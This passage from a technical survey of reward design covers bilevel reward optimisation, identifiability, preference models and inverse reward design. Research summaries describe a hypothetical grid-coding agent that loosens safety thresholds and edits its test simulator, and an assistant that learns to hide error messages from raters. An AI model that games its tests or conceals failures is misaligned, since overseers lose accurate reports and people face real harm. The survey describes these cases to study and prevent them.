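The first term is the indirect effect. It favours changes to the reward that make high-scoring trajectories more likely. To calculate it, the designer needs $\nabla_\nu\theta^*$, the rate at which the learner's best policy responds to the reward. There is usually no formula for the best policy, but there is a condition that it satisfies. At the optimum, no small change to the policy improves its return, so $\nabla_\theta V(\nu,\theta^*(\nu))=0$. This stays true as $\nu$ varies, so the derivative of the left-hand side with respect to $\nu$ must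 also be zero:

$$\nabla^2_{\nu\theta}V+\nabla_\nu\theta^*\;\nabla^2_{\theta}V=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad\nabla_\nu\theta^*=-\nabla^2_{\nu\theta}V\,\big(\nabla^2_{\theta}V\big)^{-1}$$

This technique is called implicit differentiation. The Hessian $\nabla^2_\theta V$ measures how sharply the return falls as the policy moves away from the optimum. The flatter the peak, the further a small change in the reward can move the learned policy.

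A small example shows the whole calculation. A learner chooses between two actions, and the designer offers a bonus $x$ for one of them. The learner also gets an entropy bonus, so it takes the wanted action with probability $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$, which is 50% with no bonus and rises towards 100%. The wanted action is worth 1 to the designer, and a bonus of $x$ costs $0.1x^2$. The designer's net benefit and its derivative are

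$$G(x)=\sigma(x)-0.1x^2,\qquad G'(x)=\sigma(x)\big(1-\sigma(x)\big)-0.2x$$

The derivative is zero at a bonus of about 0.99, where the learner takes the wanted action 73% of the time and the net benefit is 0.63. A designer who treats the policy as fixed sees only the derivative's second term, the cost, and so sets the bonus to zero. The learner then takes the wanted action half the time, and the net benefit is 0.50.

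Implicit differentiation gives the same answer. Let $\theta$ be the learner's only parameter and $p=\sigma(\theta)$ the probability of the wanted action. With the entropy bonus included, the slope of the learner's objective is $p(1-p)(x-\theta)$, which is zero at $\theta=x$. At that point the mixed derivative is $p(1-p)$ and the Hessian is $-p(1-p)$, so the response is $-p(1-p)/\big(-p(1-p)\big)=1$, meaning that a small increase in $x$ raises $\theta$ by the same amount.

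The best bonus is close to what the action is worth to the designer only by coincidence. If a bonus of $x$ cost only $0.02x^2$, the best bonus would be about 2.2, more than twice what the action is worth, and the learner would take the wanted action 90% of the time. The designer would offer this much because the learner responds only partially.

### What the derivation assumes

The method works only if the learner's best policy changes smoothly with the reward, but the parcel robot switches routes abruptly when the penalty passes 1.71. The designer's utility is therefore flat on both sides of a single jump, so its slope doesn't show whether to raise or lower the penalty. An entropy bonus replaces the jump with a gradual change in utility.

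The bonus is needed in the two-action example too. Without it, the best $\theta$ for any positive $x$ is infinite, because the learner always gains by making the wanted action more likely. There is then no finite optimum to differentiate, and both derivatives in the formula shrink to zero as $\theta$ grows. Chakraborty and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that the learner has a unique best policy and that the eigenvalues of the Hessian are bounded away from zero. They also assume that the designer can calculate all the derivatives exactly, but in practice they have to be estimated from samples.

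Under these assumptions, they prove that the average squared gradient falls in proportion to $1/T$ after $T$ updates to the reward. The updates therefore approach a point where small changes to the reward no longer help. In the two-action example, the only such point is the best bonus. In general there may be many such points, some much worse than the best.

The main text of the PARL paper also contains a formula for the Hessian that appears to be missing a term. Write $\Psi_h=\sum_{j\le h}\log\pi_\theta(a_j\mid s_j)$ for the log-probability of the actions taken up to step $h$. Differentiating the expected return twice gives

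$$\nabla^2_\theta V=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_h\gamma^h r_h\big(\nabla^2_\theta\Psi_h+\nabla_\theta\Psi_h\nabla_\theta\Psi_h^{\top}\big)\Big]$$

The printed formula has only the first term in the brackets. It omits the second, an outer product that arises because changing the policy also changes how often each trajectory occurs. This omission can reverse the sign of the result. For example, consider a learner with no entropy bonus that receives a reward of 1 for the wanted action, which it takes with probability $\sigma(\theta) = 0.25$. The full formula gives about 0.094, which matches the second derivative of $\sigma(\theta)$, while the printed one gives about −0.047. The general derivation is unaffected because it requires only the true Hessian, but a program that used the printed formula could adjust the reward in the wrong direction.

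### Avoiding the Hessian

Even the correct Hessian is impractical for large models, because a policy with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, and the method needs its inverse. Shen and colleagues also object that the expected return is not a concave function of the policy's parameters, so the derivative of the best response may not be well defined.

Their alternative lets the designer choose the reward and the policy together, with a penalty for choosing a policy that the learner would not adopt:

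$$\max_{\nu,\theta}\;U(\pi_\theta)-\lambda\Big(\max_{\theta'}V(\nu,\theta')-V(\nu,\theta)\Big)$$

The term in brackets is the difference between the best policy's return and the current policy's return under the same reward. It is zero exactly when the current policy is optimal. The designer can compute its slope with respect to the reward using only first derivatives, by adding up the reward's derivative along trajectories from the learner's best policy and subtracting the same sum for the current policy. This still requires training a nearly optimal policy for each new reward.

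With a finite $\lambda$, the designer can settle on a policy slightly better for their purposes than the one the chosen reward would produce. In the two-action example with $\lambda=10$, the solution is a bonus of 0.97 and a policy that takes the wanted action 74.5% of the time, but a learner offered that bonus would take it only 72.6% of the time. Shen and colleagues prove that the gap in return shrinks as $\lambda$ grows, but halving the permitted gap means doubling $\lambda$, and the number of updates grows at least in proportion to $\lambda$. With their second penalty, built from the values of individual actions, $\lambda$ can grow more slowly, but the learner must be regularised.

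*Bilevel reinforcement learning via the development of hyper-gradient without lower-level convexity* keeps the implicit derivative but finds a way to calculate it without the Hessian. With an entropy bonus of weight $\alpha$, the best policy is unique and has the form given in the previous section, $\pi^*\propto\exp(Q^*/\alpha)$, where $Q^*$ is the action's best achievable value. Differentiating the logarithm of that formula gives

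$$\nabla_\nu\log\pi^*(a\mid s)=\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\big(\nabla_\nu Q^*(s,a)-\nabla_\nu V^*(s)\big)$$

where $V^*$ is the best achievable value from the state. Both terms on the right are expected sums of the reward's derivative along trajectories from the best policy, which a program can estimate by running the policy. In the two-action example, raising $x$ by a small amount raises the value of the wanted action by the same amount and the value of the state by $\sigma(x)$ times as much. The formula therefore gives $1-\sigma(x)$, which is the derivative of $\log\sigma(x)$.

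An experiment on the Atari game BeamRider shows that a reward can be useful even when it describes people's preferences poorly. The reward model produced by this method predicted about 54% of preferences correctly, barely better than chance, while the one from the method of Christiano and colleagues predicted about 85%. Yet the first led to policies that averaged about 8,460 under the game's true reward, against 6,125 for the second. These are averages of only five runs, and the scores of the better method varied widely. The paper's explanation is that one part of the gradient fits the preferences while another steers the reward toward producing better policies.

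### Shaping the reward for a language model

In RLHF, the KL penalty makes the learner respond only partially to the reward, much like the learner in the two-action example. With a penalty of weight $\alpha$, the best policy for a language model is

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\alpha}$$

where $y$ is a reply and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives a good reply 10% of the time and a bad one 90% of the time, and a good reply is worth 1 to the designer and a bad one 0. If the designer uses these values as the reward, with $\alpha=1$, the trained model gives the good reply only 23% of the time. The designer's own utility is not the best reward here, because the learner is also maximising something else.

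Stackelberg reward shaping, a 2026 proposal for language models, treats this as a leader–follower problem in which the designer anticipates the pull of the reference model and chooses a reward that offsets it. In the example, a reward of 4 for the good reply would raise its share to 86%.

Multiplying every reward by four has the same effect as dividing the KL weight by four. Shaping can do more when the designer raises only some rewards. But designers usually include the KL penalty because the reward model makes mistakes, and raising the reward for a reply that the model has scored wrongly makes the mistake worse. If a designer values staying close to the reference model for its own sake, the utility should include that value. The learner and the designer then have the same objective, so the reward needs no correction.

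### Language models that write rewards

Designers can also search for a reward without derivatives. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search (2010)* used an algorithm that varies small programs and keeps the most successful ones. It found rewards that helped agents learn better than the task's natural reward did. Such searches are difficult because testing each candidate means training a learner from scratch. Singh and colleagues could test 54,000 rewards in the experiment with the boxes because their worlds were tiny.

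A language model can make better first guesses. Eureka, whose button-pressing rewards appeared in the first section, has a language model write several reward functions as code. It trains a policy on each and measures how well the policy does the task. The language model then receives a summary of the training, including how each part of the reward changed, and writes improved versions. The language model therefore makes the leader's choices in the bilevel problem. Later systems, such as the one in *MLREF*, also use language models to design rewards.

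The loop suits this view of rewards because nobody has to recognise a good reward by reading it. Eureka's eight button-pressing rewards were all attempts at the same goal, and training a policy on each showed how differently they worked. The language model isn't guaranteed to reach even a local optimum, but it can make changes that a gradient step can't, such as adding a reward term for moving the robot's hand towards the button.

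### Who supplies the utility?

All of these methods need a way to score the policy. Singh and colleagues counted meals, PARL takes $U$ as given, and Eureka needs a measure of success. A critic can reasonably say that this only moves the problem from writing the right reward to writing the right utility, since any mistake in the utility will misguide the search for a reward.

Scoring a finished performance is often much easier than guiding a learner towards it. It is easy to count the worms a bird eats, but few people would have guessed that the bird's reward should weight novelty nearly seven times as heavily as eating. The score can arrive late, cover a whole lifetime, or use information that the learner never sees, and it need not be a Markov reward.

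This works well for goals like pressing a button, where success is easy to check. It works less well for goals like walking, where some of the humanoids in the first section earned high rewards with unnatural movements. A search over rewards would make the problem worse if it used the same flawed measure as its utility, because it would test many rewards and keep the one whose policy scored highest, even if the high score came from a flaw in the measure.

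*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies how much harm a misspecified reward can cause, using the example of a hypothetical coding agent that runs the software for an electricity grid. The agent's reward depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. A capable agent can reduce outages by loosening the thresholds and pass the tests by modifying the simulator. Both changes raise its reward, and together they create a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. An incompetent agent would be harmless because nobody would accept its code.

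In this model, the designer's true reward $r^*$ assigns each outcome a value between −1 and 1. The agent receives only a proxy, $\hat r$, then learns exactly how the world works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. There are two baselines for comparison. The first, $V_0$, is the value of the best policy that can be chosen without knowing anything about the environment or the designer's wishes. The second, $\bar V$, is the value a capable agent achieves by maximising the best reward that contains no information about either. The model assumes that $\bar V$ is close to zero and $V_0$ is much higher, because a robot acting at random mostly falls over, while a highly capable robot with an arbitrary goal may rearrange the world. An outcome is catastrophic if its value is below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two baselines.

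The main theorem gives the minimum amount of information about $r^*$ that the proxy must contain if the agent is to stay above the threshold on average:

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\;d_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(\bar V+\bar\sigma/2)\big)$$

The first factor depends on $p_{\text{att}}$, the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over possible environments. This probability matters because the designer fixes the proxy before anyone knows which outcomes are possible, so the proxy has to identify enough safe outcomes that the agent is likely to be able to bring about at least one. The second factor measures how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome. It compares two weighted coins, one that lands heads with probability equal to the threshold and one that lands heads with probability slightly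 above $\bar V$. Here $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the value achieved under the second baseline.

For example, suppose the threshold is 0.5, the second coin's chance of heads is 0.001, and no outcome has more than a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable. The second factor is then about 4 bits and the bound is about 4 billion bits. A comparison between two options provides at most one bit. At four seconds each, 4 billion comparisons would take one person about 500 years without a break.

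The theorem depends on some strong assumptions. The least realistic is that the values of different outcomes are independent, so that learning the value of one gives no information about any other. In reality, someone who dislikes one blackout will also dislike a similar one a minute later. Marklund and colleagues address this with a second theorem, in which outcomes are divided into groups. All outcomes in a group have the same value, but the values of different groups are still independent. The bound has the same form, except that $p_{\text{att}}$ is now the chance of reaching a group.

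They expect the bound to remain enormous because they think similar outcomes are about equally attainable, so if one outcome in a group is unattainable, the rest are too. That is plausible for narrow groups. But if "the power stays on and nobody is hurt" were a single group, a capable agent could almost always reach some outcome in it. Then $p_{\text{att}}$ would be close to 1, and the bound in the example would fall from 4 billion bits to about 4. How worrying the theorem is depends on how broadly a reward model can generalise from the judgements it was trained on, which the theorem doesn't establish.

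Marklund and colleagues also prove that a poor proxy can still be useful to a limited agent. They add a KL penalty that keeps the agent close to safe but uninformed policies. However little information the designer can provide, some proxy and penalty strength will make the agent do better than $V_0$, provided that some of the uninformed policies are better than others. The theorem does not show how to find that proxy or penalty strength. A more capable learner is always better for the designer if the reward is the designer's true utility, but extra capability can make a useful agent dangerous if the reward is only a proxy.

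Both information bounds apply to a proxy that the designer fixes in advance. A designer who trains a policy, watches what it does and then revises the reward is in a better position, because the revised reward can reflect what the agent proved able to do. Marklund and colleagues suggest continual updating of this kind to reduce the risk, but leave open when it works. The designer would have to notice the loosened thresholds before the blackout, which means testing the agent where a blackout would do no damage.

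## The view that feedback is evidence about the goal

The methods in the previous section need someone to supply the designer's utility. A third group of researchers doubts that anyone can write it down reliably. They treat everything the designer provides, including a hand-written reward, as an observation from which a learner can infer the goal:

$$P(\text{goal}\mid\text{feedback})\;\propto\;P(\text{feedback}\mid\text{goal})\;P(\text{goal})$$

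The last factor is the prior, or how plausible each goal was before any feedback arrived. The factor before it is a model of the person, which gives the probability that someone with a particular goal, in a particular situation, would provide this feedback. The situation matters because a designer who tested the parcel robot in a dry building may care about wet floors even though they wrote no penalty for them.

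### Rewards that fit the same feedback

When several rewards would explain even unlimited feedback equally well, the true reward is only partially identifiable. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out how much ambiguity about the reward remains under different kinds of feedback. They write $f(R)$ for the data that reward $R$ would produce, and define the invariance partition of $f$ by grouping two rewards together if $f(R_1)=f(R_2)$. With enough data, a learner can identify the group that contains the true reward, but not which member it is.

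That may not matter. Let $g(R)$ be whatever the designer needs from the reward, such as the set of optimal policies. The feedback is sufficient if rewards in the same group always agree on it:

$$f(R_1)=f(R_2)\;\Rightarrow\;g(R_1)=g(R_2)$$

The comparisons in the first section failed this test because arrival rewards of 10 and 5 led to the same preferences between the two routes but opposite policies.

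One change to a reward that never affects the optimal policies is potential shaping. It assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, with zero for states where the task ends. It then adds a discounted difference in potential to the reward for each step from $s$ to $s'$:

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The parcel robot gets a reward of 10 for arriving, with $\gamma=0.9$. If the first square of the passage has a potential of 200 and every other state has a potential of 0, the robot earns an extra 0.9 × 200 = 180 for entering that square and loses 200 for leaving it. The passage still returns 180 − 0.9 × 200 + 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, and the lobby still returns 9. Stepping in and out of the passage gains nothing, because 180 − 0.9 × 200 = 0. Along any complete trajectory the added terms cancel, except for the potential of the starting state, which is the same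 for every policy.

Skalse and colleagues assume that people compare trajectories by discounted return, using the learner's own discount factor, and repeat each comparison so often that the learner knows the exact odds of each choice. If the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and people can compare clips of any length, the odds determine the reward for every step that can occur. If people compare only complete trajectories from the start, the learner cannot detect potential shaping with the same potential for all starting states, or determine the reward for steps it can never reach. Neither ambiguity affects the optimal policy in that environment.

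People who never make mistakes when comparing outcomes reveal less about the goal than people who sometimes do. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a safe action earns 0 and a risky one is equally likely to win 11 or lose 10. The risky action is optimal because it is worth 0.5 on average. If the win were worth only 9, the risky action would be worth −0.5 and the safe action would be optimal. In both cases, someone who always picks the better outcome prefers winning to playing safe and playing safe to losing, so these comparisons cannot show which action is optimal.

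With Bradley–Terry noise, a person would mistakenly prefer the safe outcome to the win about once in 60,000 comparisons if the win is worth 11, and about once in 8,000 if it is worth 9. In theory, this difference is enough to tell the two values apart, but only if people make mistakes at exactly the rate the model predicts. Asking about gambles, as in the procedure of Bowling and colleagues, would be more practical. For example, a person could be asked whether a coin flip between winning and losing is better than playing safe.

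In a fixed environment, most kinds of feedback are enough to find an optimal policy. Skalse and colleagues show that exact scores, noisy comparisons and demonstrations by a good enough expert all suffice, while noiseless comparisons may not. The parcel robot's comparisons failed because the raters added up rewards without discounting, while the learner discounted them. Finding an optimal policy is also easier than ranking all policies. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that demonstrations of optimal behaviour almost never determine the full ranking.

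### When the environment changes

Designers often learn a reward in one place and use it in another, where the remaining ambiguity can matter a great deal. Suppose that 90% of lobby crossings end cleanly and 10% end in a collision. One possible reward gives 1 for a clean crossing and −4 for a collision, and another gives 0 and 5. Both average 0.5 per crossing, so they lead to the same behaviour, and nobody could tell them apart by watching an expert's choices. In a busier building where half of all crossings end in a collision, the averages become −1.5 and 2.5, so a robot that had learned the second reward would choose to cross the lobby despite the collisions.

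Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result. In inverse reinforcement learning, a learner infers the reward only from how someone acts. The average reward it infers for an action could then take any value wherever that action has different effects in the new environment. Comparisons of recorded trajectories can rule out the reward that favors collisions, because raters see which crossings ended badly. But the comparisons give no information about events that could not happen in the original building.

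Changing the discount factor causes a similar problem. Suppose the robot with the reshaped passage reward discounts at 0.89 instead of 0.9. Under the original reward, the lobby returns 8.90 and the passage 7.05, so the lobby is still best. Under the reshaped reward, the passage returns 180 − 0.89 × 200 + 7.05 = 9.05, which is more than the lobby returns. The robot earns even more by never delivering the parcel. Each time it steps into the passage and back out, it gains 180 − 0.89 × 200 = 2, and repeating this forever returns about 9.62. Skalse and Abate prove that even the smallest change in the discount factor or the transition probabilities removes the guarantee, except in environments where actions don't affect the next state.

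These are worst-case results. A learning algorithm that favours simple rewards is unlikely to choose one that gives a reward of 180 for entering a passage and a penalty of 200 for moving on. Skalse and Abate note that if the true reward is probably simple and the algorithm favours simple rewards, the learned reward can be close to the true one with high probability. In that case, the assumption about simplicity rules out rewards that the feedback can't. Feedback from several environments can also narrow the range of possible rewards, because a reward has to explain people's behaviour in all of them.

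### Models of human choice

So far the learner has had a correct model of how people's feedback depends on their goals. Real people are less predictable, and Skalse and Abate ask how wrong the model can be before the inferred reward misleads. If the model assumes optimal demonstrations, any error can make the inferred reward misleading. A model that tolerates more error assumes that people choose each action with a probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q)$, as in the earlier discussion of entropy bonuses. With this model, the inferred reward still ranks all policies correctly if only $\beta$ is wrong, but not if anything else is. If the designer needs only the optimal policies, the inferred reward is good enough as long as people take the best actions more often than any others.

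The standard model for comparisons may be wrong in a more basic way. It assumes that people judge each clip by the sum of its rewards, which Knox and colleagues call the partial return. They argue that people also consider where a clip starts and ends. Suppose a van loses 1 for each step until it reaches its destination, and two clips begin five steps away. The van drives two steps closer in one clip and two steps further away in the other. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the standard model predicts that people will choose each equally often, although most people would surely prefer the van to get closer.

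Their alternative measures the regret of a clip, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. If the outcome of each action is certain, the regret is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\Big(\sum_t r_t+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

where $V^*$ is the best achievable return from a state. For the van that gets closer, this is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. For the van that drives away, it is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. With a logistic choice rule, 98% of people would prefer the clip with less regret.

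The difference also affects what we can learn from comparisons. Adding the same amount to the reward for every step changes the partial returns of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the predicted choices stay the same. But if the van earns +1 per step instead of −1, its best policy is to avoid the destination forever. Skalse and colleagues avoid this problem by letting people compare clips of different lengths. Christiano and colleagues instead make every episode equally long. Comparisons based on regret also avoid it, because the shift changes which clips are optimal. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind always identify the optimal policies.

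They tested both models on people recruited online, who first learned to drive a delivery van around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars and hitting a sheep cost 50. After excluding people who seemed not to understand the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average prediction loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, against 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the answers people chose. Regret describes the preferences better, but neither model predicts individual choices well. Both led to nearly optimal policies when there was plenty of data, and regret did so more often when there was less.

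The participants knew the rewards and had practised the task, which helps people recognise good decisions. Raters who can't tell whether a clip shows good play will not judge it by regret. The two models also make the same predictions when the clips start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. Comparisons of complete replies to a single prompt meet these conditions, so the choice of model matters more for clips of robots, or for conversations that continue after the rater has judged them.

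*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by partial return. The learner fits the negative of the regret and uses it as a reward. If actions have deterministic outcomes, this is potential shaping with $V^*$ as the potential, so the optimal policy stays the same. However, comparisons of equally long clips don't determine whether a constant has been added to the reward, and with a large enough positive constant, the van would again learn never to arrive. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) instead considers how to get people to judge in line with the preference model.

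### Raters who see only part of the behaviour

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a rater who sees only part of each trajectory, forms beliefs about what happened, and prefers the trajectory with the higher expected return under those beliefs. Standard RLHF assumes that the rater saw everything, so the reward it learns reflects the return the rater believes a trajectory has, which can differ from its true return.

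In their main example, an assistant installs software and the rater reads the log. The assistant can run a command that hides error messages. Suppose a visible failure is worth −5, skipping the installation is worth 0, and a hidden failure is worth −6 because it is harder to fix. A rater who sees no error message might think there is a 20% chance that the assistant hid a failure and an 80% chance that it skipped the installation. The log without an error message then looks worth −1.2, so the rater prefers it to a log that shows the error, and the assistant learns to hide failures. If the rater thought the chance of a hidden failure was 90%, the log without an error message would look worth −5.4, and the rater would prefer the log that shows the error.

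Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The policy looks better than the truly optimal one because it makes the rater overestimate its value more. The opposite problem is overjustification, in which a policy gives up real value to stop the rater from underestimating it. For example, an assistant might print a long, unwanted log to show that an installation worked. Lang and colleagues prove that if the rater's view is a fixed function of what happened, any suboptimal policy that RLHF prefers to the truly optimal one must have at least one of these faults.

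A learner given the raters' exact beliefs could correct for some of this. Lang and colleagues prove that comparisons would then determine the return of each trajectory, apart from a constant and any differences that average out to zero under those beliefs. In the installation example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. Comparisons therefore determine only the average value of the two cases, and a reward that puts an enormous value on suppressing messages can fit the data perfectly. In four small tests with simulated raters, standard RLHF never found the optimal policy, while a version given the raters' beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the comparisons had not determined which policy was optimal.

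### Small errors and large regret

Even with a good model of the person, a learned reward will contain errors, and a reward with a small average error can still lead to bad choices. Suppose one action makes up 0.1% of the data. It is worth 0, every other action is worth 5, and the reward model is exactly right except that it overrates the rare action by 10. The average error on the data is 0.001 × 10 = 0.01. But the learner chooses the action with the highest score, so it takes the rare action every time. Its regret is 5 per choice, and the average error on its own choices is 10. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) studies this mismatch between error and regret.

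A small enough average error guarantees low regret in a one-step choice like this. If every action makes up at least a share $p$ of the data and the average error is $\varepsilon$, the learner can lose at most $\varepsilon/p$. But this bound is large when $p$ is small. Here it is 0.01/0.001 = 10, and a language model can write so many different replies that $p$ is too small for the bound to be useful.

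A KL penalty helps if it is strong enough. If the reference policy takes the rare action 0.1% of the time, the trained policy takes it about 13% of the time with a penalty weight of 1 and about 96% of the time with a weight of 0.5.

Another option is to measure the reward model by its correlation with the true reward under a base policy, as *Correlated Proxies* (2024) does. In the example that correlation is −1, which makes the problem obvious, but only because the other actions all have the same value. If their values varied with a standard deviation of 1, the correlation would be about 0.95 and the error would be easy to miss.

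*STARC* (2023) defines distances between rewards that take every policy into account. Two rewards have a distance of zero exactly when they rank all policies the same way, so the parcel robot's original and reshaped rewards count as identical. A small distance guarantees low worst-case regret, and a large one means high regret is possible. But computing such a distance requires the true reward, so these distances are more useful for testing methods than for checking a reward model in practice.

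Developers of language models usually check a reward model's accuracy, meaning how often it picks the reply that people preferred. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how well accuracy predicts the result of training. They made ten reward models from the same language model by flipping different shares of the preference labels. They treated each one in turn as the true reward, with the other nine as proxies, and measured how much of the possible improvement each proxy produced. The rank correlation between accuracy and improvement was 0.75 when the policy picked the highest-scoring of several replies, and 0.61 with reinforcement learning. Proxies with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results.

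With reinforcement learning, accuracy was more informative on pairs comparing a very good reply with a middling one, probably because training moves the policy towards high-scoring replies. The experiment used no KL penalty, so reward errors do more harm than in ordinary RLHF, and its "true" reward was itself a reward model.

### Inverse reward design

A hand-written reward is also evidence about the goal. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. Her reward works well on test maps of dirt and grass. Later the robot comes across lava, which the reward doesn't cover. A robot that optimizes the reward as written drives straight through. But a penalty for lava would have made no difference on the test maps, so its absence isn't evidence that she is indifferent to lava.

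Inverse reward design turns this reasoning into a calculation. The designer's hand-written reward is a proxy with weights $\tilde w$, and the unknown true reward has weights $w$. Both are weighted sums of features $\phi(\tau)$ of a trajectory, such as the number of steps on grass. The training environment is $\tilde M$, and $\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)$ describes how the designer expects a robot with the proxy to behave there. The likelihood of the proxy is

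$$P(\tilde w\mid w,\tilde M)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\beta\;\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)}\big[w^{\top}\phi(\tau)\big]\Big)$$

Designers are therefore more likely to write a proxy if the behaviour it produces in the training environment is good according to the true reward. $\beta$ represents the designer's skill. When $\beta$ is zero, the designer picks a proxy at random, and when it is large, the designer almost always picks the best one.

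The expectation in this formula is $U(\pi_r)$ from the bilevel problem, the designer's utility from the policy that a reward produces. In the bilevel problem the utility is known and the designer looks for the reward. Here the robot knows the reward and looks for the utility that would have made it a good choice. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

$$P(w\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\;\propto\;\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,w^{\top}\tilde\phi(\tilde w)\big)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w),\qquad\tilde Z(w)=\int\exp\big(\beta\,w^{\top}\tilde\phi(v)\big)\,dv$$

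where $\tilde\phi(v)$ stands for the average features of the behaviour that proxy $v$ produces in training. The denominator accounts for how well the designer could have done with other proxies.

Suppose the parcel robot's designer can set the lobby penalty to either 0, which sends the robot through the lobby, or 2, which sends it through the passage. Beforehand, the designer is equally likely to mind or not mind the robot meeting visitors. The passage is worth 7.29 in both cases, while the lobby is worth 9 if the designer doesn't mind and 4 if the designer does. The designer chooses a penalty of 2. With $\beta=1$, a designer who doesn't mind would do this 15% of the time, and one who does mind would do it 96% of the time. The posterior probability that the designer minds is therefore 0.96/(0.96 + 0.15), or about 86%.

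The training building had no wet floors, so designers who hate wet floors and designers who don't care about them were equally likely to write this proxy. The robot's posterior about wet floors therefore equals its prior. It has learned about visitors, but it knows that it is as uncertain about wet floors as it was before.

Calculating $\tilde Z$ exactly would require computing the robot's behaviour for every proxy the designer might have written, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two approximations. The first samples a limited number of proxies. The second treats the behaviour that the designer's proxy produces in training as if it were a set of $\beta$ expert demonstrations and applies inverse reinforcement learning.

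The robot also needs a way to act on its uncertainty. Maximising the expected reward is not enough, because that is the same as using the average of the plausible rewards. If lava is as likely to be good as bad, its average value is zero and the robot drives through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a set of plausible weights and plan for the worst of them at each step:

$$\tau^*=\arg\max_{\tau}\sum_{s_t\in\tau}\;\min_{w\in\{w_i\}}w^{\top}\phi(s_t)$$

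### Lavaland

The experiments used Lavaland, a grid with four types of terrain: target, dirt, grass and lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The researchers measured how often the robot entered lava.

In two simple versions, the robot had features that identified the terrain. One tested for side effects by adding lava, which the proxy had never been used with. The other tested for reward hacking, in which a learner earns reward in a way the designer didn't intend. The robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but at test time the first classified lava as grass and the second classified it as the target. A robot that relied on the second sensor would drive into lava to collect the reward. A robot using inverse reward design accounted for the fact that a reward based on either sensor would have worked equally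 well in training, so it went to a target that both sensors identified.

In two harder versions, the robot had no feature for lava. It received 50 numbers for each square, and their distribution depended on the terrain. The intended proxy reward was 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one version, the researchers fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of the familiar terrains. In the other, they trained a classifier to label each square as one of those terrains and assigned the rewards to its labels.

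In the simple versions, a robot using inverse reward design entered lava less often than one that took the proxy reward literally. It also avoided lava when the reward was a linear function of the raw numbers. The version with the classifier was much harder for every method, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target before the robot evaluated it.

### Testing the assumptions

The robot has to know where the designer tested the reward. If it wrongly believes that the training maps contained lava, it will treat the missing penalty as deliberate and drive through the lava. If the designer did consider lava and decided it was harmless, a robot that doesn't know this will make unnecessary detours. Marklund and colleagues assume instead that a proxy depends only on the true reward and reveals nothing more about the environment. Inverse reward design's advantage depends on knowing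 which environment the designer had in mind, but few designers record everything they considered.

The designer also has to be reasonably good at writing rewards, at least for the training environment, and even experts sometimes write rewards that don't rank behaviour as they intend. The model allows for random mistakes but not for a consistent bias, such as always forgetting safety. The Lavaland experiments didn't test it on human designers, because the researchers chose the proxy rewards themselves, at random in the simple versions.

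The set of possible rewards has to include one close to the true reward. If the robot described terrain by its colour values, probably no weighted sum of those values would express what the designer wants. The same concern applies to any goal that a Markov reward cannot express.

A robot that plans for the worst case by avoiding everything unfamiliar will avoid lava, but it will also ignore an unexpected pot of gold. Its behaviour also depends on what it treats as zero reward. If staying put counts as zero under every plausible reward function, the robot will move only when moving is better under all of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by setting zero at the average features of the training behaviour. They suspect this worked because the test maps were so similar to the training maps, in which case it would work poorly in very different environments. *Risk-averse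 Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) still relies on cautious planning, favouring actions whose reward varies little across the plausible goals.

### Asking the designer

The robot could ask about whatever is uncertain instead of avoiding it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a program that buys flights. Its designer would pay 5 dollars to avoid a layover and 3 dollars to avoid flying overnight. She adds a penalty for layovers, sees the program pick the right flight, and stops without noticing that she forgot about overnight flights. Her reward shows only which of the available flights she liked best.

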